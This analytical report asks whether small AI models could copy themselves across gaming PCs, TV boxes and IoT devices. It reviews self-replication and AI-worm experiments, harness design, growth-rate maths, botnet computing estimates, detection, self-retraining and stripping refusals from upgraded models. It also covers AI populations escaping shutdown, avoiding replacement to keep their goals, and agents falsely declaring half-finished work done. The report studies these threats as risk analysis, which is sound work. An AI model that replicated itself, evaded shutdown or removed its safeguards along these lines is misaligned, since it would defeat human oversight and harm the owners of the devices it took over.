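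The researchers tested installing the model separately. They attached real graphics cards to the five machines, gave the agent administrator access, and asked it to set up both the model and a copy of the worm. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. Launching the worm without its own model worked in 30 of 32 attempts. Palisade's 27B agent also lost 11 of its 27 transferred copies at the step of starting the model. Guan and colleagues think better software packaging would close much of the gap in their own test. That seems likely, because installation is an ordinary engineering problem that a person can solve once for all later copies.

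### How big was the worm's model?

Guan and colleagues withheld the name of the model, which dates from 2025, but details of the shared pool allow a rough estimate of its size. The model could answer about three questions at once on a card with 80 GB of memory and about six on one with 96 GB, so the extra 16 GB held the text for three more questions, at about 5 GB each. On the 80 GB card, three questions would take up about 16 GB, leaving about 64 GB for the model and its supporting software.

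The model needs twice the memory of the largest gaming card. A laptop with 128 GB of unified memory could hold it, but few people own one. The team estimates that Nvidia has sold 15 to 20 million datacenter cards in four years, most of them with enough memory for this model. So the Toronto result concerns a threat to organisations with datacenter hardware. It applies to home computers only if a model small enough to run on them can do the same work.

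A model that fits on one graphics card may be able to copy itself to new machines. The worm's model was not especially capable, and on its own it wrote faulty commands and repeated approaches that had already failed. The researchers compensated with a harness that divided the work into phases, kept notes, supplied relevant guidance at each step and used ready-made tools for the routine parts of copying. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. Building such a harness takes skill, but every copy then comes with it. Palisade used general-purpose harnesses without this tuning, so its 27B model could probably do better even without new weights.

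The harness also gave the model public information about flaws disclosed after its training ended. Three of the machines had such flaws, and the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts against them. A population of old models on old machines could therefore exploit newly disclosed flaws, as long as its copies could still get public information about them.

### How soft were the targets?

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected the results to look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also reports his point that an intruder would be very conspicuous if it sent 100 GB across a company's network for every machine it captured.

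Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each of their targets had a single, easily exploited flaw, and none had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company would use. Once exploited, each application also gave away login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The researchers reply that they mainly wanted to show what happens after a break-in, and that they expect AI hacking skills to keep improving.

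The Toronto network was also easy to attack in other ways. Every machine had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or other defensive software. Guan and colleagues say they chose these conditions to test how well the agent reasons about and exploits weaknesses, rather than how well it finds rare targets or avoids detection. They argue that their central finding does not depend on these conditions. The flaws themselves came from standard catalogues of real weaknesses, some of which criminals have used on a large scale. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so a criminal's version could be harder to detect than theirs.

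The replies are fair but incomplete. A target's weak security makes no difference to whether a 27B model can install and start itself, and an agent that had rented a machine would go through the same steps. But security does affect how many suitable machines a copy can find. Suppose that one reachable machine in a thousand has both a good enough graphics card and a flaw the agent can exploit. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to look at about 3,000 machines to replace itself once. Ordinary scanning software could rule out most of them quickly, but defenders watch for scanning. Neither experiment estimates the true proportion, which could be far lower than one in a thousand.

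O'Reilly's point about size is weaker for small models. A 27B model at 4 bits is about a ninth the size of the 122B Qwen's file, and smaller than many video games. Transferring it might still stand out on a company's network, but probably nobody is monitoring the traffic on a home connection.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The experiments are far from that. Palisade's longest chain covered four machines, all of which the researchers had chosen and prepared. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking methods. These worries overlap because a criminal could lose control of such an agent.

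### What would change on a home computer

Air and colleagues are right that the two smaller of their successful models would fit on a gaming card, at least when quantized to 4 bits. But several conditions that helped their agents would be less favorable in a home.

A gaming card leaves an agent less memory for text, including the record of its own work. When an agent failed after handing over to the second agent, it was typically because this record had grown too long for the model to hold or because the file transfer had timed out. An 80 GB card has 26 GB left for text after loading a 27B model at full precision, while a 24 GB gaming card has only 10.5 GB left even with the 4-bit version. Newer models need less memory per token, and a harness can shorten the record as it goes, but an agent on a gaming card would still have less room for the record of a long and messy installation.

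Transfers would also time out more often. Sending the 4-bit file over a slow home connection takes about three hours, while a complete step in Palisade's chain took less than an hour. A harness with a longer timeout would fix this, and so would downloading the weights from a public site.

Most gaming PCs run Windows, whereas the Fudan and Palisade agents worked on Linux, the system that most servers use. The Toronto network included some Windows servers, and the worm was less successful against them. It succeeded in 63% to 72% of its attempts at the most familiar kinds of attack, which mostly involved Linux, but only 34% to 49% in a harder group that included gaining administrator rights on Windows. Guan and colleagues partly attribute this to training data, since most written advice about running Windows assumes a person clicking on menus.

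An agent would also have to break into a home PC differently. Palisade's agents attacked web applications, which few people run at home, so the 33% success rate is weak evidence about the chance of breaking into a home PC. The Fudan results are better evidence for an agent that already had access.

A direct test would be simple to set up with a 4-bit 27B model, two gaming PCs, ordinary home internet and a login for the second machine. The model would probably succeed in copying itself fairly often. Fudan's agents did something similar in 2024 with older models, and software for running models on home computers has become easier to install since. Each copy would take several hours, compared with one hour for Palisade's, which is slow for a worm but fast enough for a population whose copies last for weeks.

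## Can a model spread across devices too weak to run it alone?

A model too big for any one device can run on several if each holds part of it. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran a 26B model this way on 15 cheap TV boxes, but people had split the model and installed it. When the researchers tested whether a model could do the spreading itself, each device received a small model that fit on it whole, and a much larger model on a separate server made the decisions.

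William Zhou and Daniel Freeman studied this question for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they argue that small models may be months away from replicating on internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. They expect such a population to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days, and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. They tested the parts of this scenario separately, so their argument depends on how well the parts work together.

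### How devices share a model

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of a few thousand numbers, does arithmetic on it with its own weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer's output gives the probability of each possible next token. Different layers can run on different machines because a layer needs only its input, its own weights, and the results it has stored from earlier tokens. The first machine runs its layers and sends the resulting list to the second, and so on. The last machine picks a token and sends it back to the first, which starts on the next token.

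The list is only a few kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in about five milliseconds. The best-known forerunner is Petals, an open-source system in which volunteers connected over the internet each run some of a large model's layers on their own graphics cards. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) describes the TV-box setup as similar to Petals.

Splitting a model across machines solves the memory problem, but it doesn't generate a single text any faster. The machines run one after another, so when 15 of them work on one text, 14 are idle at any moment. The group can use that idle time to work on other texts, which raises its total output.

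A group is also more fragile than a single machine. If one box is unplugged, its group stops until another device takes over its layers, even though, as Wallstreetcn claims, the loss would make no difference to a large network of boxes. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is 86%. A group could keep duplicate layers on spare boxes, but then it would need more boxes.

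### Fifteen TV boxes

The boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Each box held two layers of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights for those layers would have taken up about 3.5 GB, leaving almost no memory for the operating system. The researchers therefore quantized the model, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). At 4 bits, each box's share would be about 0.9 GB.

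The group produced 0.39 tokens per second, a rate of about 34,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 English words, a day. An agent that writes 300 tokens of reasoning and commands at each step would take 13 minutes per step and complete about 110 steps a day. This is enough to check on a few machines and make simple plans, but it is far too slow for long projects. Generating the 160 million tokens that Qwen3.8 27B used on Artificial Analysis's tests would take 13 years.

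The agent also needs time to read. If each device can do 10 billion operations per second, a guess for a cheap processor, the group would need about 18 minutes to read a record of 20,000 tokens. It could save the results to avoid repeating the work at every step, but if it lost a device, it would have to recompute that device's share.

The boxes make sense only for a population that gets them for free. Fifteen of them cost $825, about the price of a used RTX 3090 gaming card, which can run a slightly larger mixture-of-experts model nearly 300 times as fast.

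All 15 boxes were on the same local network, whereas hijacked boxes would mostly be in different homes. The extra distance would slow the group only modestly. If each hand-off took 30 milliseconds longer, speed would fall from 0.39 to 0.33 tokens per second. Home routers would be a bigger problem because they normally block incoming connections, so some boxes might need another machine to relay their messages.

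A population could avoid splitting a model across devices by using one small enough for a single device. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 1B model on a home-automation board with 4 GB of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, 33 times as fast as the TV boxes, while the board continued its normal work. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one failure, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of devices. A 4B version would not fit in the board's spare memory. On devices like these, the choice is between a very weak model that answers quickly and a much better one that is slow and depends on many devices.

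### What the models did without help

ifanr's *AI学会「寄生繁殖」了，Anthropic 用 15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) lists the four stages into which the researchers divided replication: finding a target, gaining control of it, setting up inference there, and spreading onward. The third is harder than it sounds. An agent on an unfamiliar device has to choose software that suits the hardware, find versions that work together, and deal with whatever errors come up.

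Several models took part in these tests, and the one that made the decisions was never the one it installed.

| Test | Made the decisions | Installed model | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inference | People | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 15 real TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 types of machine | Worked on 8 types |
| Full cycle | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 emulated Android devices | Reached all 8 in 4 of 5 runs |

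The hardware test used nine types of machine, ranging from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board, to a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090. The 9B model got Llama running on eight of them, which is good evidence that a model of that size can adapt to different machines. Installing Llama is also a fair stand-in for the model installing itself, since the two are about the same size and need similar software. But the 9B model's success rate per attempt, rather than per type of machine, seems to have been much lower.

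In a separate test, Qwen3.5 9B set up inference on an unfamiliar device in 45% of first-generation attempts. Each new instance then inherited the code, working environment and short notes of the one before. Over six generations, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, with no change to the model's weights.

That would raise a population's reproduction number by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 if everything else stayed the same. Some of the gain may not carry over to new devices, because an instance that inherits a working environment may be finishing a half-completed installation, whereas a copy arriving on a new device would inherit only the code and notes. The code and notes would help most on devices of the same make, and a botnet of cheap TV boxes would contain many such devices.

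The researchers let Qwen3.5 9B consult Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck, but this helped little because, according to Wallstreetcn, the small model could not formulate useful questions. A population with a few strong machines and many weak ones would probably do better to run the decision-making on the strong ones, as the Toronto worm did.

### The full cycle

To test all four stages, the researchers rented eight cloud machines, ran an Android emulator on each, and put them behind a firewall. They planted a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all seven other machines in four runs and six in the fifth, for a total of 34 out of a possible 35.

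GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the cycle. Zhou and Freeman write that models with 30B parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when putting them together.

The researchers made the task easier in two main ways. They left a port on each device open with no login, so the agent didn't have to get past a password or exploit a security flaw. They say this makes the result an upper bound on real-world success. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that they also ran GLM-5.2 on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it.

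The second simplification matters more. GLM-5.2 spread a harness and Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model from 2024, but it never copied itself, so this was not autonomous replication. If someone had switched off the server, the installed copies of Llama would have had to continue the spread alone, and models of that size all failed the easier copying test at Fudan University in 2025. Like the Toronto worm's main runs, the experiment had a single point of failure that a real rogue population would need to avoid.

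The emulated devices also probably had more memory than a TV box. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 4 GB, which is all the memory one of the real boxes has. Unless the researchers compressed the model much further, a real box could not have run it alone. An agent on real boxes would need to recruit several, divide the model among them and keep the group working. The full-cycle test did not include this step, and people did it in the TV-box test.

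### How fast could it grow?

A model that needs several devices must capture several for each new copy. If an agent tries *n* devices before its own group fails, each attempt adds a device with probability *p*, and a copy needs *g* devices, then

R = p × n ÷ g.

If 45% of attempts succeed, each copy of a model that needs 15 devices would have to try at least 34 for the population to grow. A 9B model takes up 4.5 GB at 4 bits and might run on three devices, so each copy would need only seven attempts. The smallest model that can do the job therefore has a large advantage, even if a bigger one makes fewer mistakes.

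Speed also limits growth. ifanr reports the researchers' estimate that Qwen3.5 9B, running at TV-box speed, would need 28 to 51 hours to set up inference once. If each copy started a new attempt immediately after the last, and 45% of attempts produced a new copy, the population would double every two to four days. This agrees with Zhou and Freeman's "doubling time of days". The calculation leaves out the time needed to find devices and get into them. A group's second and third boxes would also take extra work, although an agent could reuse its method on identical boxes.

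Even at that pace, a population could grow from one copy to 133,000 in about 51 days if nothing stopped it, since that takes about 17 doublings at three days each. In practice, growth would slow as the population lost devices and ran short of easy targets.

### What two million boxes would add up to

The figure of 133,000 comes from an illustration in which the researchers divided Kimwolf, a botnet that held more than two million devices at its peak, into groups of 15. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per group, 133,000 groups would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. But Wallstreetcn reports 80,000, and both it and ifanr equate this computing power to about 40 H100 chips.

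The two token figures don't match. A total of 80,000 would require 0.6 tokens per second from each group, about 50% more than the TV boxes achieved. The higher figure may assume each group works on more than one text at once, which would use some of the boxes' idle time. For a single text per group, 52,000 is the better estimate.

Either way, the total is tiny by datacenter standards. If 40 H100s produce 80,000 tokens per second, each produces 2,000. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB from memory per second, so by the bandwidth rule it can produce about 1,700 tokens per second with this model on a single text, and several times that when it handles many texts together. The botnet is therefore probably equivalent to fewer than 40 H100s, and Nvidia has sold millions of datacenter cards.

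The estimate also assumes that every device can take part. According to Wallstreetcn, some of Kimwolf's devices were cheap routers, which may have too little memory to hold two layers. Others would be switched off or busy playing video.

The botnet's output would also be less useful because each agent would run slowly. Forty H100s can generate hundreds of tokens per second for a single agent. The botnet would have 133,000 agents that each write 34,000 tokens a day, and adding more boxes would not speed up any one agent. The agents could do simple work that divides easily, such as looking for more devices, but they would be very slow at work that requires long chains of reasoning.

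However, computing power is a poor measure of how hard the population would be to remove. A company can switch off 40 rented chips in minutes, but clearing two million boxes could require action by up to two million owners. Sharing inference among weak devices therefore helps a population persist much more than it helps it have an effect.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

ifanr describes the problem as two lines that have not yet crossed. A model has to be small enough for cheap devices, which the researchers put at about 30B when the devices share it, and capable enough to complete the whole cycle. In October, the models that could do the whole job were too large, and those that fit were not good enough.

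Zhou and Freeman base their forecast on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one number. Small open-weight models have gained about 13.7 points a year. If that continues, Zhou and Freeman expect these models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after, though they call the estimate rough.

At 13.7 points a year, small models gain about three points between the study's publication and the end of December, so the forecast implies that the best ones were only about three points behind in October. Each point of error in that gap would shift the date by nearly four weeks. Even if the gap were twice as large, small models would catch up by the spring of 2027.

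Qwen3.8 27B passed GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index in August. Two months later, however, Zhou and Freeman reported that models of 30B parameters and under still made mistakes when they combined the steps of replication. A small model may therefore match GLM-5.2's score before it can replicate as well as GLM-5.2 does.

General scores only loosely predicted replication in the Fudan experiments, and in Palisade's tests a 27B model succeeded while GPT-5 never did. A better test of the forecast would give the newest small models the eight-device task and require each one to copy itself.

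TV boxes can run Gemma 4 26B-A4B only because it reads few weights per token. A dense model such as Qwen3.8 27B reads nearly seven times as many, so on the same 15 boxes it could be up to seven times slower, producing as few as 5,000 tokens a day. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because some of the delay comes from passing results between boxes. Still, Palisade's dense 27B model replicated more often than its 35B mixture-of-experts models, so the small models that are best at replicating may run worst on cheap devices.

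A 27B model that matches GLM-5.2 would be more dangerous on gaming PCs than on TV boxes, because it could run on a single graphics card, at least a hundred times faster, without having to coordinate several devices. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence of danger from capable home computers than from weak devices such as smart ovens.

### How outside experts reacted

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and head of the software company CIQ, argued on X that no model in the experiments had replicated itself, hacked anything or acted on its own initiative. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the target devices required no login.

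Kurtzer is right about self-replication, since GLM-5.2 installed a different model, and right that the full-cycle test doesn't measure how often an agent could break into a real device. Evidence on that has to come from experiments with security flaws, such as those at Palisade and in Toronto, and their targets were easy too. The point about launching the programs also has some merit, since Palisade's agents rarely succeeded when they had to start the agent on the new machine themselves.

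The instructions to spread are a weaker objection to the experiment. Someone who released a population on purpose would write the same instructions, so the experiment is still relevant to whether a released model could spread. However, it gives no evidence that a model would decide to replicate on its own.

The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do. According to the Ars Technica report, the experiments revealed significant challenges in building such a worm, but the results were still cause for concern.

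Zhou and Freeman concede much of this. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," they write in a passage Saxton quotes. They compare today's AI worms to the coding agents of early 2024, which showed promise but could not do much reliably. The comparison is reasonable for installing models, where a 9B model already succeeds about half the time. It is less convincing for a group of TV boxes that finds new members and replaces lost ones, because the study tested neither ability on real boxes.

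The researchers draw a stronger practical conclusion than their critics do. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to make devices harder to infect and to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". Making cheap devices more secure is worthwhile anyway because ordinary botnets already exploit them. Whether replicators would be permanent depends on how quickly they can capture new devices compared with how quickly people can clean infected ones, and the experiments measured only part of the capture rate.

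## How much do the weaknesses of small models hold a population back?

A model that fits on a home computer makes more mistakes than the leading models, and a rogue population would have nobody to correct those mistakes. Its copies would have to install software on unfamiliar machines, notice when something breaks and repair it, for months. A small model that sometimes copies itself in a laboratory might not be able to do this for that long.

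The doubt rests largely on how errors compound. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is

P = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (November 2026), Huang, Hua and colleagues measured how failures compound over long tasks. They built 105 tasks on real software, most of them with six segments, each starting from the state the previous one left. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, their success rates fell to 47% and 16%.

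The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that can fix their own mistakes. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and repairs four out of five errors before they do damage, only 1% of its steps end in a lasting error. Its success rate over 20 steps then rises from 36% to 82%, the same as that of an agent that gets 99% of its steps right but can't repair its errors.

Agents can also retry when they fail to copy themselves. If a failed attempt wastes only time, an agent with a 36% success rate needs about 2.8 attempts per new copy, compared with 1.2 at 82%. The weaker model then reproduces at 44% of the stronger one's rate. That would be a serious loss, cutting a reproduction number of 3 to about 1.3, but the population would still grow.

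However, a model fails at some tasks every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Copies with identical weights would tend to fail on the same tasks. A population can skip a machine that is too hard to break into, but it has to solve a problem that affects all its machines at once, such as an update that breaks the software its model runs on. If no copy could solve it, the population would die out regardless of its size.

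### Small models against the frontier

A model's size matters more than whether its weights are open. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 40%, 20 points more than the closed GPT-6 Luna. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 748B parameters and needs far more memory than a typical home PC has.

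The gap is wider on security tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the best closed models on 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine. The closed models gained full control of the program using about 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never gained full control. Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results.

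A model small enough for a home computer would probably do worse than Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar limit in another model, which attempted 50 security challenges. It was competent at standard attacks but could not carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. Comparable open-weight models performed at the same level.

Most of the recent performance figures for models that fit on home computers come from the models' makers. Thinking Machines says its Inkling 2 Mini beats every open model under 100 billion parameters at agentic coding, according to KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The model takes up about 20 GB and runs on a laptop with 32 GB of unified memory.

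Qwen3.8 27B scores 73% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but only 5.6% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1. These figures come from the company RadixArk, as reported in Le Fil IA's *RadixArk lance DaisyRose-27B, un modèle de 27 milliards de paramètres* (2026). A small model can therefore score well on one version of a test and very poorly on a newer version.

Frontier models also struggle with long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 48% of the tasks, and the 15 models together passed only 17% of their runs. A population that used a frontier model would fail long tasks less often, but it would still fail many of them.

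### How long a task can a small model do?

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can run unattended. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public frontier models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

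Figures for open models are scarce and old. A comment on *how far behind are open models*, an online discussion, puts Kimi K2 at 58 minutes in November 2025, and even that model is far too big for a home computer. For a small model, the horizon has to be estimated from its lag behind the frontier:

horizon ≈ 27 hours ÷ 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6).

A lag of six months gives 8.5 hours, a year gives 2.7 hours, and eighteen months gives about 50 minutes. The estimate assumes small models lag as far behind on long tasks as on general tests, but the Terminal-Bench 4.1 score suggests they may lag further.

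The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

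Even the lower estimates may be enough for a population to persist. A skilled person would probably need an hour or two to set up a model on an unfamiliar machine, much of it spent waiting for files. Keeping the model there for a year would mostly involve separate short tasks, such as restarting after a power cut, freeing up disk space or reinstalling a missing program. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. Ordinary scripts can do some of this maintenance without a model.

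Errors still compound across these small jobs if failing any one of them can be fatal. Suppose a copy faces 50 such jobs a year. If it survives each with 99% probability, it lasts two years on average before its own mistakes end it. At 95%, it lasts less than five months. But a population of the weaker copies could replace its losses if each copy produced one new copy about every five months.

Large projects, such as training a better successor or planning a complicated crime, require a model to stay on track for much longer than survival does. They involve many decisions that depend on earlier ones, and a mistake may not show until weeks later. Weak models therefore limit a population's effect on the world more than its ability to survive.

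### What exactly are small models bad at?

Guan and colleagues, who built the Toronto worm, argue that models that run on a single graphics card mainly lack knowledge. Such a model might correctly identify a server's weakness but fail to recall the exact syntax of a command. They suggest that these models already reason well enough to be dangerous, and that a harness can supply the missing facts as they become relevant.

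One of their results fits this view. In an average run across the 33 machines, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses but took full control of only 23.1 machines, so it was better at working out what was wrong than at acting on it. However, its harness did much more than supply facts. It checked that the agent had achieved one goal before starting the next, rejected plans that had already failed, and forced the agent to change approach when it was stuck. Those features make up for weak reasoning and poor recovery from error, so the worm's success doesn't show which of the model's weaknesses mattered most. The model was also about twice the size that the largest gaming card can hold.

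A better test would run a small model and a frontier model in the same harness on the same targets, with and without the reference material. If small models mainly lack knowledge, the material should close most of the gap between them. Using flaws that became public after both models were trained would make the test cleaner, since neither model could already know them.

In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) ran close to half of this test in a harmless setting. They had a frontier model write instructions for building scientific workflows, then gave the instructions to 21 open-weight models. In repeated trials, the best open-weight model scored 0.76, against 0.82 for Claude. This result supports the Toronto hypothesis only if the gap is much larger without the instructions.

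A harness can also make the difference between failure and success. In an experiment described in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the system found all nine software flaws with expert-built assistance and none without it. Experts spent months designing that assistance, and a population might be unable to repeat the work when circumstances changed.

Poor recovery from errors seems to be a separate weakness, and the clearest evidence comes from a model that lost the ability to recover when it was compressed. PrismML shrank Qwen3.8 27B from 53.8 GB to 5.9 GB by allowing each weight only three values. This would let it run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and nearly half of the computers in Steam's survey have 8 GB or less. KIberblick's *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026) gives PrismML's own scores for the original and two compressed versions on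 three coding tests, of which DeepSWE is the hardest.

| Version | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (53.8 GB) | 30.1 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Bonsai 2 (5.9 GB) | 0 | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| Bonsai 2.5 (5.9 GB) | 27.0 | 60.1 | 75.6 |

Bonsai 2 kept three quarters of the original model's score on the two easier tests and none of it on the hardest. It tended to get stuck in loops on long runs. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* says the company then worked on the model's ability to interpret results, adjust after a failed step and keep to the goal. The next version was no larger but recovered most of the loss. Compression may also have removed some knowledge, but the retraining targeted the model's behaviour, so the recovery suggests that missing knowledge was not the only problem.

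*Staying on Task* (2026) found that eight open-weight models, five of them with 30 to 48 billion parameters, became less accurate as the text grew longer. The researchers turned reasoning off or down as far as each model allowed, so agents that reason before answering may lose less accuracy. The models had more trouble with ordered rows without numbers than with shuffled rows that had them, so a harness could help by labelling its notes.

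*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes other ways long runs fail, such as the agent forgetting an earlier decision or announcing that a half-finished job is done. A copy that declared its replication finished too early could leave behind a machine with the model's files but no working agent. According to the paper, it is still an open question how much of an agent's ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

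Slowness is the least serious weakness for a population, since a copy on a neglected computer can usually wait. Speed also varies separately from quality. The five best open models in the workflow study by Thareja and colleagues had similar scores, but their median response times differed twelvefold.

### Is the deficit only a delay?

Small models are improving quickly, while installing a model and restarting it after a reboot will not become much harder over the next few years. If the level of ability needed to survive stays the same, small models will eventually reach it. Air and colleagues report that the share of runs in which Qwen's 35B-A3B model took full control of the target machine rose from 36% to 81% between two versions.

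METR's doubling time gives a rough estimate of how long a population would wait for a sufficiently capable home model. If it needed a model with an eight-hour time horizon and the best home models had reached 2.7 hours, the wait would be about six months at the frontier's rate of improvement. A tenfold increase would take about a year. Small models might improve more slowly than the frontier, but open models' lag behind the frontier in security has been shrinking, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

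The counterargument is that defenders will improve too. They can use the strongest models to find flaws, write patches and look for intruders, which will make it harder to break in and stay in. If small models always trail by a year and horizons double every 3.6 months, the defenders' models will always have a horizon about ten times as long. Kimi K3's results suggest how this might look in practice. The best closed models could fully exploit many browser flaws that Kimi K3 could not, and if defenders fixed those flaws first, a weaker model would find little left to use.

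Each side is right about a different part of what a population must do. As defences improve, a model needs more capability to break into well-maintained machines and evade people who are actively looking for it. It needs little more to run on a machine that nobody maintains, because a patch makes no difference until someone installs it. Small models could therefore fall further behind a company's security team every year and still become better able to keep running on abandoned PCs.

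Defenders can't always use the best models either. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a breach by an OpenAI agent. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. AI companies could fix this by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, but until they do, defenders will have a smaller advantage than the difference in model capabilities would suggest.

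### Could a population improve itself?

A population could try to keep up by retraining its own model, but the first obstacle is memory. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. A 27B model would therefore need 432 GB, the combined memory of 18 RTX 4090s. Splitting the work between homes would be very slow, since sending one full set of corrections (54 GB at 16 bits per parameter) would take 12 hours at 10 megabits per second. Training only a small add-on to a compressed model takes much less memory, and can fit on one or two gaming cards if the training texts are short.

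Retraining would probably bring modest gains. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,272 runs by other, mostly much stronger models, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 2.6% to 4.9%. A population cut off from stronger models would have no such runs to train on. It could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. RadixArk did this with Qwen3.8 27B and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1 from 5.6% to 12%, but its DeepSWE score rose only from 42.2 to 46.2. PrismML had reported a DeepSWE score of 30.1 for the original model, about 12 points below RadixArk's figure, so different test settings seem to have changed the score about three times as much as the retraining did.

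Reinforcement learning would suit a population trying to get better at replication, because success is easy to measure by whether the new copy answers. Other improvements are harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. If frontier models have trouble judging which research is worthwhile, small ones are unlikely to direct their own improvement well.

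Downloading a better model is far easier. On Artificial Analysis's index, Qwen's 27B model scored 42 in version 3.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 52 in version 3.8 a few months later. A population could have made the same gain by downloading the new version once per machine, or by downloading it once and sharing it among its members. The population would depend on companies continuing to publish good small models. If they stopped, its abilities would stagnate while the defenders' kept improving.

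An upgrade could also end the population. The new model would have its own safety training and might refuse to carry on, as Qwen3.5 122B did in most of Palisade's runs. Even if whoever released the population had removed the first model's refusals, the population would have to remove the new model's refusals itself or find a version that someone else had altered. A model that spread to pursue its own goals would have another reason to be cautious about upgrading, since its replacement might not share those goals.

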